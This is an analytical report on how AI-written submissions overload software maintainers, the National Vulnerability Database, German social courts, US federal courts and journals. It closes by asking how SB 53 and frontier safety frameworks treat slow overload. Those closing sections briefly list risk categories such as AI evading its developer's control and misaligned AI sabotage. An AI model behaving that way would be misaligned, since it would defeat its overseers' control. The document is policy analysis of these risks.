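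Companies that own their code have fixed vulnerabilities much faster than volunteers have. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as Glasswing's dashboard recorded for open-source projects in half a year. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own software and didn't have to go through volunteers. But many of them also depend on open-source components and have to wait for the maintainers to fix those.

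### The National Vulnerability Database

After a flaw becomes public, most organisations need to know how bad it is and whether it affects them. For years, many got this information from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST staff added a severity score and a list of affected products to each new CVE entry, a process NIST calls enrichment.

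NIST (2026) states that submissions increased by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, but the real increase may be smaller. Published CVEs rose from about 18,300 to about 48,000, an increase of about 160 percent. The second number is about 2.6 times the first, so NIST may have reported the ratio as the increase.

NVD staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year. That was still about 6,000 fewer than the year's new entries, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now enriches only those that attackers are known to have exploited, or that affect software the federal government uses or software an executive order defines as critical (Security Boulevard, *NIST to Stop Rating Non-Priority Flaws Due to Volume Increase*, 2026). It still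 lists the rest, but marks them as lowest priority. NIST moved most of its existing backlog into a similar category, "Not Scheduled".

AI has added to NIST's backlog but can't be its only cause, because the backlog began in early 2024, two years before accurate AI vulnerability reports became common. At the time, NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. Also in early 2024, the Linux kernel's developers began issuing their own CVE numbers, which they give to almost any fix that might affect security.

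Others must now do some of the work that the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to do. Part of it falls to those who submit entries, because the NVD now relies on their severity scores for low-priority flaws and no longer routinely adds a second score to other flaws. This may not work for curl, which issues its own CVE numbers but rejects the standard numerical scoring system and rates severity with one of four words instead. The rest of the work falls to the security teams of organisations that run the software. These teams had relied on the NVD to set their priorities, a security executive told Underhill (2026) in *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*.

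Moving work from a central office to its users can increase the total amount of work. Suppose an NVD analyst needs an hour to work out which products a flaw affects. If the analyst stops doing this and 1,000 companies each spend ten minutes on the same question, the total is about 167 hours. In practice, many companies will pay a commercial service to do it once for all its customers, and some won't do it at all. Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular entry, but it is hard to know which entries to ask about before someone has analysed them.

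NIST says that flaws on the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities never entered the NVD's backlog, because staff always handled them first. This triage protected the most urgent work, but it came too late for the first victims, because a flaw joins the list only after attackers have begun to use it.

### AI tools that check and repair

AI could relieve this load if it checked reports and wrote patches as well as it finds flaws. GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested part of this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. A Microsoft model scanned six well-known projects, GitHub staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a fix. Together they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). By November 15, the maintainers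 had fixed 55 of the reported problems and released 14 of the fixes, according to a Taiwanese news report (商傳媒, 2026, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*).

The pilot's fix rate of 56 percent is far above Glasswing's 12 percent. The comparison makes the pilot look more effective than it was, because its six projects had all received money from a GitHub security fund, but sending fewer and better reports with a suggested fix probably did help. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six, said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report.

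In the pilot, paid experts did the checking instead of volunteers and spent about two days on each project. At that pace, one team would need more than five years of working days to cover the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, though companies with Microsoft's resources could pay for many teams. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the same group of Microsoft researchers also used AI on the Linux kernel, where 59 reports led to 38 accepted fixes. So AI combined with skilled people adds capacity, but the number of skilled people still limits how much.

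AI-written patches would reduce that dependence if people could trust them. In August 2026 the password company 1Password published tests of 6,080 patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had written for six recent vulnerabilities. Only 26.0 percent of the patches fixed the vulnerability without materially changing anything else (Tarre, 2026, *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds*). Another 20.1 percent fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9 percent left the vulnerability in place, created a new one or did both (1Password, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*).

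1Password chose hard cases, in which a complete fix required changes in several places, so results for typical flaws may be better. However, *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) tested 64 vulnerabilities and found a similar rate of fully correct patches, 24.8 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the study's patches scored an average of 0.83 for keeping the program working but only 0.25 for closing the hole. A patch that keeps the program working without closing the hole is easy to accept by mistake, because the program still passes its usual tests and a maintainer in a hurry may mark the flaw as fixed.

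Testing can catch many of these failures. If the original report includes a working attack, the maintainer can run it against each patch and discard those that don't stop it. If one patch in four works and the failures are unrelated, eight attempts have a 90 percent chance of producing at least one good patch. The real chance is probably lower, because a model fails on some flaws every time. The test also won't reveal new vulnerabilities that a patch introduces. Developers have released stronger models since both studies, but the results still give a maintainer good reason to read every AI-written patch before accepting it, which takes up much of the time the patch was supposed to save.

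In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Fifty-nine percent of maintainers said contributions had grown since generative AI appeared, and maintainers judged a quarter of incoming code changes to be low quality, according to *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. On large projects the figures were 69 and 31 percent, and maintainers there worried more about burnout than about code quality. But three in four maintainers used AI to help check contributions, and people who used AI thought it cut their reviewing time by more than 40 percent, as Zorz reports.

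If that estimate is right, a reviewer can handle about two-thirds more work than before. That would cover a moderate increase in reports, but not the doubling that curl saw between 2025 and May 2026, and it would fall far short of the increase on the Linux kernel's list. The estimate is based on people's own impressions, and about one in five developers said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks, which often include reviewing vulnerability reports.

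### A hurried change of cryptography

In December 2026, security teams learned that they might also have to replace some of the cryptography that protects the internet sooner than planned. NIST had published standards in 2024 that should resist quantum computers, and most organisations expected to have until the 2030s to adopt them. On December 2 the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up. Three days later, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, without saying which algorithms were affected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* in The Record.

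Here AI creates work for defenders even without any attacks or false reports. An organisation has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including in products it bought years ago, then replace them and check that everything still connects. In 2024 the White House estimated that this would cost the federal government about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems. That is about $0.7 billion a year over ten years, or about $2.4 billion a year if agencies had to finish in three. The skilled people they need are already busy with patches.

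Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their switch in the first half of 2027. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, one of the libraries where such a change has to be made, intend to leave during the same months. Large companies can probably manage the change. It will be hardest for small devices and neglected software, which seldom get even ordinary updates. The earlier move away from SHA-1, a method for verifying that data is unaltered, has been slow. Researchers showed in 2005 that it was weaker than intended, and NIST's deadline for abandoning it is the end of 2030.

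The switch is a single large project with a known end, unlike the flood of reports, so governments can fund it and companies can schedule it. AI can also do some of the tedious conversion, as it did with old code at Google and Airbnb.

### Whether attackers are using more flaws

A growing backlog of flaws hurts the public only if attackers exploit them. Attackers exploited more flaws each year through 2025, but the number of published flaws grew faster. VulnCheck counted 639 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2023, 768 in 2024 and 884 in 2025. New CVEs rose from about 29,000 to about 48,000 over the same period, so the exploited flaws were equal to 2.2 percent of new CVEs in 2023 and 1.8 percent in 2025. The US government's stricter list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew by 245 entries in 2025, after about 186 in each of the previous two years.

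Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that the average time between a patch and the flaw's first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Most of that fall happened before AI could have helped much. In VulnCheck's figures for 2025, about 29 percent of exploited flaws showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published, up from about 24 percent the year before.

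Faster exploitation makes a patching backlog more dangerous. In 2024, Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the government's list of exploited flaws once patches were available. If extra load lengthens that delay, attackers who need only five days to exploit a flaw gain many more days to use it.

Exploitation can rise even when defenders aren't overloaded. When attackers discover a flaw that no defender knows about, even a security team with time to spare can't patch it in time to prevent an attack. Overload is to blame only if the flaw was already waiting in someone's queue. A useful measure would therefore be how often attackers exploit flaws that someone had already reported privately to maintainers. This data is hard to collect because projects and companies keep those reports secret, for good reason.

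The exploitation figures also end before Mythos Preview and the flood of accurate reports in 2026, so they serve mainly as a baseline. There are two reasons to expect attacks to rise above it. First, the duplicate reports that frustrated Torvalds show that people with similar tools often find the same flaw independently. Attackers can use such tools too, so a flaw that waits for months in a private queue is less likely to stay secret than it used to be. Second, the head start Glasswing gave defenders may be short. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* reports a British government finding that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also held for Mythos Preview, models like it would have become available elsewhere between August and November 2026. At the start of November, Anthropic knew of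 patches for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

Most newly reported flaws, however, appear to be minor. Between October 2023 and October 2026, curl received a great many reports but had only one flaw rated high in severity. Attackers also need few flaws to succeed, and they already had tens of thousands of published ones, so thousands more may not change much. If patching continues, each fix removes a flaw that attackers might later have found, and well-maintained software could end up safer than it was before AI. The danger is greatest in widely used programs that no one has time to repair.

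## Courts, agencies and journals facing AI-written submissions

Courts can't stop accepting lawsuits the way the maintainers of curl could refuse vulnerability reports for a month, and the law requires many agencies to answer every application. Courts, agencies and journals used to have some protection because lawsuits, formal objections and research papers took a lot of effort to write. AI has removed much of that effort, but somebody still has to read the submissions.

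### How the effort of writing limited demand

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting stories because it was receiving so many written by AI. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the same pattern in courts, newspapers, legislatures and journals, which all relied on the difficulty of writing to limit the number of submissions.

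Readers could also use that difficulty to judge quality, because a paper that engaged closely with earlier research was usually the work of someone who had read it. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, says moderators often can't recognise a worthless AI-written paper even by skimming the full text, according to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) on DSHR's Blog. The same post mentions a researcher who used an AI tool to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment he had never performed.

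Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a simple model of who enters when writing gets cheaper. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or drop the matter, and chooses whichever has the highest expected payoff. Filing alone is best when the value of the claim, v, lies in this range:

c/s ≤ v ≤ (p − c)/(w − s)

Here c is the dollar value of the effort of drafting the papers oneself, p is the lawyer's price, and s and w are the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer. Suppose drafting takes effort worth $2,000, a lawyer costs $10,000, and the chances of winning are 20 percent alone and 60 percent with a lawyer. People file alone for claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000, and drop anything smaller. If AI reduces the effort of drafting to $200, the range for filing alone widens to between $1,000 and $24,500.

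A few of the new cases come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Most are probably small claims that people used to drop, and some of those are valid. A small claim can take a judge as long to decide as a large one.

### How researchers found the 84 surges

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges, the broadest evidence that this is happening to governments. They began with 12 countries and 13 kinds of government business, from taxes to planning consultations. For each combination, an AI model with web search listed services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. A human reviewer discarded 78 straight away. AI models then researched and criticised the remaining 2,210 in up to five rounds each, and the reviewer made the final decisions, accepting 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

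Each case needed a specific way for AI to make submissions easier to produce, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public body or other reputable source that attributed the change to AI. The last condition excluded the most candidates. The researchers imposed it because a recession or a new law can also raise demand, and they couldn't separate the causes for thousands of services. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

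In 87 percent of cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves through the usual channels. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. This helps explain why requests more often grew in complexity than in number. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. But the pattern may partly reflect what officials can notice, since they can often recognise AI prose in a letter but can't tell when an AI has filled in a form.

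The dataset contains only services where someone reported a surge, so it can't show how common such surges are. It also can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and only 25 cases include figures for volume over time. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't the cause, many officials would have had to make the same mistake independently. But the officials' judgments may not be independent, since people in these jobs in different countries read much the same news about AI and could easily all blame it. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out every surge that nobody publicly blamed on AI.

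### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues report that caseloads at some of them rose by 55 percent in 2025, and that the courts largely attribute this to AI.

The same researchers list 13 factors that may predict whether a surge will hit a service and how much damage it will do. They don't apply the list to their own cases, but the social courts illustrate it. Five factors concern the likelihood of a surge. AI can write legal letters, and anyone can use it for free or cheaply. The courts accept free text from people without a lawyer. Writing a convincing complaint used to require some knowledge of social law, which kept many people away. Winning can be worth months of income.

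The other eight factors concern severity. Four are about how well the service can absorb extra work. For example, a judge reading long letters can't speed up the way a computer checking standard forms can. The other four are about law and money. Each successful claim costs the state money, and some budgets assume that many people will never claim what they are owed. Budgets and entitlement rules may also be hard to change. Courts must examine every argument carefully, even if AI wrote it, as the judges' association NRV (2026) points out.

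The figure of 55 percent comes from the worst-affected courts. Across Germany, ordinary suits at social courts rose by 10 percent in 2025 and urgent applications by 47 percent, according to a judges' journal survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). An urgent application asks for a provisional decision when the applicant can't wait, for instance because the rent is due. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, then rose by 125 percent in the first seven months of 2026.

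These figures show a weakness in triage. Courts deal with urgent cases first, but applicants themselves request urgent treatment, and AI makes that easy. Many of the applications run to 20 pages or more. Judges have to read them to tell which are truly urgent, and ordinary cases wait in the meantime.

Nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI, because the courts don't count AI-written filings. The social court in Gelsenkirchen can only estimate their share from experience (Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen, *Pressemappe 2026*, 2026). Other causes are plausible too. Hesse's social courts, where cases rose by almost 20 percent in 2025, also point to economic strain (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). Groups that support benefit recipients say job centres have become much harsher.

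Germany's social courts have also handled heavier caseloads in the past. New cases fell by about 182,000 between 2010 and 2024, which the social association VdK (2026) attributes partly to lost trust in the justice system. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, ordinary suits rose by 9 percent in 2025 but were still about 15 percent below their 2017 level, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The higher caseloads of the past are reassuring only if the courts have kept the staff they had then.

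Some German social courts coped well in 2025. In Detmold, new cases rose by 11 percent, yet the backlog shrank slightly (Sozialgericht Detmold, *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*). In Duisburg, where the court's president largely blames AI for a jump in urgent cases, the backlog grew by 4.4 percent, but the average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65 (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*). These results predate the steepest rise. In August 2026, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the justice system (Rath 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

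### People without lawyers in American federal courts

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of cases had a party without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 percent, and there were 41,490 such cases, compared with an earlier average of 23,210. By May 2026 that year's count had reached 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

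Each of these cases also makes more work. Shah and Levy counted the entries in court records, such as motions, responses and orders, during a case's first 180 days. Cases with a self-represented party averaged 16.9 entries before AI and 23.3 by the spring of 2025. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court rose by 158 percent.

Even so, the courts resolved about the same share of these cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic. One reason is that people without lawyers still account for a minority of cases, and total civil filings were only about 14 percent above their earlier average. Judges may also have had some slack, or they may have spent less time on each filing. Court records don't show which, and the second would be a hidden harm of the kind Oliva found at the London bank.

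Shah and Levy found little change in case outcomes, which suggests that AI didn't mainly bring in hopeless cases. Judges dismissed 63 percent of the resolved cases, up from 60 percent, while settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent and outright losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. *The New Pro Se* reports less favourable results for complaints whose style suggested AI. They cited more law than other complaints from the same period but didn't win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others.

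Both findings can be true. *The New Pro Se* estimates that AI wrote about 14 percent of the freely drafted complaints in its sample. If that share of all complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one point. AI-style complaints also came more often from first-time filers, so inexperience may explain part of the difference.

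### Whether AI caused the American increase

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. They do have direct evidence that people use AI in complaints. A commercial detector flagged AI-generated text in one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and in 18 percent of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors are unreliable, especially on kinds of text that developers did not test them on. It also argues that the study overlooks debt and politics. More households were falling behind on their loans, and in 2025 the federal government abandoned many of the cases it used to bring for consumers, so people had to sue for themselves. The largest yearly rise also came in 2025.

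Zhang and colleagues use prisoners as a comparison group because prisoners file in the same courts but seldom have access to a chatbot. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among other people than among prisoners, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison removes the effect of changes that applied to everyone in a district, such as a new filing rule. It can't rule out debt or weaker consumer protection as causes, because these mostly affect people outside prison. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI.

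AI is probably responsible for much of the increase in people suing without a lawyer, though the political changes of 2025 may have added to it. In civil rights suits, where people usually have to write their own complaint, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 percent before ChatGPT to 38 percent in 2025. Filings didn't rise in California's small-claims courts, where a one-page form is enough. If economic hardship were driving the increase, those filings should have risen too. Self-representation in federal courts also stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022, including during the 2008 financial crisis.

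Federal courts can't easily expand to meet the demand. Congress sets the number of judges and last increased it substantially in 1990. The courts' guidance also forbids judges from drafting opinions with AI, according to Shah and Levy.

### Journals and preprint servers

Science has a similar problem, but its reviewers are mostly unpaid and can decline. DSHR's Blog reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen by 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT. By February 2026, more than half of the submissions contained some AI-written text. The number with little or no AI text fell, so AI seems to account for the whole increase. The journal's editors found that manuscripts with more AI text were harder to read.

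arXiv was already receiving about 24,000 papers a month in late 2024. In addition to its limit of two papers a month per submitter, it announced a penalty in May 2026 for authors who clearly haven't checked what an AI wrote. Evidence can be a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover remark from the chatbot offering to make further changes. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue has to accept the author's work before arXiv will.

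This penalty takes little work to enforce, since a moderator needs to find only one clear sign of carelessness and doesn't have to judge the science. It also doesn't affect people who use AI carefully. But it will probably catch fewer papers each year, because better models invent fewer references and authors can ask another model to remove the remaining traces.

Some reviewers also use AI. The detection company Pangram judged that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference, were written entirely by AI. As with AI code review, this adds capacity only if the AI reviews are good, and an editor processing thousands of fluent reviews can't easily tell whether they are.

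### How governments respond

Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, sometimes only with advice on using AI. The researchers describe four broader kinds of response:

| Response | Cases | Speed | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as fees or limits | 14 (17%) | Fast | Deters people with little money or digital skill |
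| Lower benefits or stricter eligibility | No count given | Usually needs new legislation | Some people in need receive less or nothing |
| Redesign, such as structured forms | 13 (15%), all small changes | Years for large projects | Can make applying easier |
| AI tools in processing | 21 (25%), mostly for single steps | Legal limits slow wider use | Could shorten waits, but people may struggle to challenge errors |

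Measures to limit mass submissions can be very simple. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. In the Netherlands, a narrow legal change stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations, which removed their reason to file so many.

Fees and limits do little about long requests, but British law lets public bodies refuse a freedom of information request if finding the answer would cost too much or if the request is vexatious, as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes. The cost limit depends on the work of answering, so good writing doesn't exempt a request from it.

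Schmitz and colleagues don't expect surges to pose a severe operational risk, because fees, limits and similar forms of friction contained earlier ones. They predict that governments will keep choosing friction because it is the only response they can introduce once a surge has begun. So that governments can avoid depending on it, they recommend identifying in advance which services are exposed, adding digital identity checks to those services, and finding out which measures the law allows.

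The argument is convincing for services that can legally charge people or limit their use, but weaker for courts and welfare offices, which the researchers place among the more exposed services. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, and a limit on lawsuits may conflict with the right to go to court. Some friction will also stop working as AI improves, just as the puzzles websites use to block bots are no longer reliable. And a court that reads each case less carefully may show no operational failure.

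### A fee for urgent applications

Germany is now considering charges for using its social courts, which are free for claimants in most cases. Saxony's justice minister, who has complained of filings up to 300 pages long, is weighing a fee, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the justice ministers of the German states agreed in November 2026 to look into a personal contribution for AI-written urgent applications.

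A fee limited to AI-written applications would be hard to apply, because the courts can't reliably identify them. A fee for everyone would also deter people with good cases. In 2025 about one in three completed suits against job centres led to at least a partial correction of the decision, according to Sell. If a fee deterred people regardless of the merits of their cases, about a third of them would have won something.

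The fee might deter weak cases more than strong ones, since people who expect to win are more willing to pay. But many people without lawyers don't know how strong their case is. People who need an urgent decision because they have run out of money are the least able to pay the fee, and refunding it to winners wouldn't help those who can't pay upfront. Identity checks meant to stop fraud caused a similar problem in California in 2020, when they delayed honest claimants' unemployment benefits.

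NRV instead suggests that courts offer a simple online application with assistance, modelled on pilot projects for civil cases. The application could collect the facts a judge needs, leaving people little reason to submit 20 pages of AI-written argument. Building this system would take longer than introducing a fee, and some people would still submit long arguments.

### Arms races and suppressed demand

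Schneier and Sanders call these conflicts arms races, in which both sides use the same technology against each other. Authors use AI to write papers, and reviewers use it to assess them. Job applicants use AI to write letters, and employers use it to screen them. Courts have begun to use it to sort cases. Schneier and Sanders expect that AI will help the receiving side but never give it a lasting advantage.

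In court, the opposing parties are also in an arms race with each other. Shah and Levy found that cases in which both sides had lawyers generated 23 percent more entries in their first 180 days than before AI. If one side files ten more pages and the other responds with ten more, neither gains much, but the judge has 20 more pages to read. German courts may see the same escalation. In September 2026, conservative lawyers in Bavaria demanded AI tools for judges as a matter of "equality of arms", according to Bayerische Staatszeitung.

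The comparison with an arms race can suggest that institutions should try to defeat AI-written submissions, which makes sense for a magazine that wants only human writing but not for a court. A court has to decide whether a claim is valid, and that doesn't depend on whether AI wrote it, so even a perfect AI detector would be of little use to a judge. Schneier and Sanders make a related point about fairness. Rich people have always been able to pay others to write for them, and AI gives similar help to everyone else. They object when a lobbying firm uses AI to send letters in the names of many supposed citizens, but not when one citizen uses it to explain a real problem.

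Courts and agencies used to receive fewer submissions in large part because many people couldn't write a complaint or afford a lawyer. In about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year, at least one side has no lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments have deliberately kept procedures difficult to limit claims. When people who were shut out apply for what they are legally entitled to, the extra work shows that the institution was already too small for its task.

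Job centres give an idea of how large this hidden demand might be. Sell reports that about half of the objections that succeeded in 2025 did so because the agency had made an error or left something out. When people don't object to such mistakes, they lose out and the state saves work and money.

Not all the new demand is justified. At Saxony's three social courts, the share of claimants who won when a judge decided the case fell from 23.35 percent in 2024 to 21.22 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate had been falling since 2022, so AI may have had little to do with it. If the number of suits grows by 19 percent while the success rate falls from 23 to 21 percent, about 9 percent more people still win. Turning away all the extra cases would reduce an institution's load but deprive those people of a decision in their favour.

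### Whether overload passes from one institution to another

The link between job centres and social courts is the strongest candidate for overload that spreads from one institution to another. People who disagree with a job centre's decision usually have to object to the job centre before they can sue, so its mistakes can become court cases. German law also lets them sue if an agency leaves an objection undecided for three months without good reason, so a backlog at the job centre can lead to lawsuits over the delay.

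From January to July 2026, objections rose by 31 percent and suits by 19 percent. Work is clearly passing from the agencies to the courts, but it did so before AI as well. Showing that overload is also passing to the courts would require evidence that busier job centres made more mistakes or missed more deadlines, and that this led to more suits. The slower growth in suits gives no sign of this yet, although many suits follow objections only after some months. Urgent applications rose much faster, which could be due to overloaded job centres, but AI and harsher decisions would explain it just as well.

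arXiv passes work on by design. Authors returning from a ban have to satisfy a journal or conference first, and since October 2025 its computer science section has required the same of review articles and position papers. The reviewers who receive this work are short of time themselves. The effect on them is probably small, since many of these authors would have submitted to a journal anyway.

Extra cases can also move up to the appeal courts. The appeal court for Berlin and Brandenburg received 3,648 social cases in 2025, about 11 percent more than the year before, according to Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg's *Bilanz 2025* (2026). But Saxony's appeal court reduced its backlog despite receiving more cases, so a busier lower court doesn't necessarily overload the one above it. Shah and Levy worry that a queue will form at US government agencies, which must answer each lawsuit against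 them while the cost of suing falls, but they don't present evidence of one.

Overload can spread from one institution to another, but there is no documented case in which AI-driven overload at one pushed another past its capacity. In Brandenburg, the social courts instead helped administrative courts handle a sharp rise in asylum cases by lending them three judges for 14 months, the Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg reports. The social courts' own caseloads rose noticeably in 2025, and if that continues, they will have fewer judges to lend next time.

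## How much weight threat models give to slow overload

AI-written submissions have strained courts, agencies and software maintainers, but so far none of them has stopped working. Anyone who thinks threat models underrate this strain first needs to show how much attention it gets now. Laws and company policies are a good place to start because they determine which harms AI developers must act on.

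### California's single-incident test

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, gives the definition. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion, and the harm must arise "from a single incident". The AI model must also have done one of three things:

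- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Slow overload doesn't fit this definition. If AI-written claims delayed benefit payments so badly that two people died in each of 1,000 towns, the 2,000 deaths would not count because no single incident would be large enough. Even if a backlog led to one disaster with hundreds of victims, the law would not cover AI's part in creating the backlog, because helping someone write a lawful complaint is not on the law's list of covered conduct. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and much smaller models can write a complaint.

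SB 53 could still cover a disaster at the end of an accumulative path. Suppose an AI attacked a power grid on its own, and more than 50 people died because the operators were months behind on repairs. The law would cover the attack but not the repair backlog that made it so deadly.

The definition may not change soon. The state must review parts of the law every year, but the review covers which models and companies the law applies to, not what counts as catastrophic. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object to other omissions, such as environmental damage and disinformation. They also point out that the law doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use to score people, which can lead to people being refused services or accused of fraud. An overloaded benefits office has an obvious reason to adopt such a system.

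The single-incident test has a practical rationale. A developer can investigate whether its model helped someone build a weapon, but it can't easily tell how much of a court's backlog its users caused. That is a fair reason to leave overload out of this law, provided someone else monitors it.

### What triggers action at AI companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the risks the company tracks most closely. There must be a plausible path to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI capability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that nobody could have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

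Overload might meet some of these criteria. AI can write complaints more cheaply than anyone could in 2021, and severe harm is conceivable. Overload would be hard to measure, because researchers can't determine how close a court is to capacity by testing a model. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, since backlogs build up slowly and governments can usually hire people to clear them. Overload might count as irremediable only if institutions could no longer recover from it.

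OpenAI tracks AI risks in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The cybersecurity category comes closest to covering overload, because OpenAI's concerns there include AI automating existing kinds of attack, which could greatly increase their volume.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk more broadly than California does, and its examples include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Severe overload could fit that description, but the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. The misalignment threshold partly resembles an accumulative path because it covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Overload could have the same effect without any sabotage.

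Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

All three companies do worry about one kind of overload, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the people who are supposed to keep it safe fall behind. OpenAI warns that its current oversight might become insufficient, and Anthropic warns that all the other threats on its list could develop very quickly. Google is concerned that society as a whole could become less able to manage AI risks. The companies apply the idea of overload mainly to the oversight of AI itself.

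### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI could more easily cover slow overload. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a risk is more likely to count as systemic if it can develop faster than people can respond or set off chain reactions, but neither feature is required. Companies that sign the code must consider harm to critical infrastructure, economic security and democratic processes when they look for risks. They may also treat the number of people using a model as a source of risk.

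However, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a flood of complaints generated by older chatbots would not qualify. The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the code and SB 53, currently addresses only those four.

| Rule or framework | Risks it names | Closest it comes to overload |
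|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks, evading control | A disaster that a backlog made worse |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | A larger volume of cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research | Several threats developing very quickly |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Society becoming less able to manage AI risks |
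| EU code | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Chain reactions and harm to infrastructure |

The similarity of these lists is weaker evidence than it looks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI also took some of its criteria from a Meta framework. If the early frameworks left overload out for a poor reason, the omission may have carried over into the later documents.

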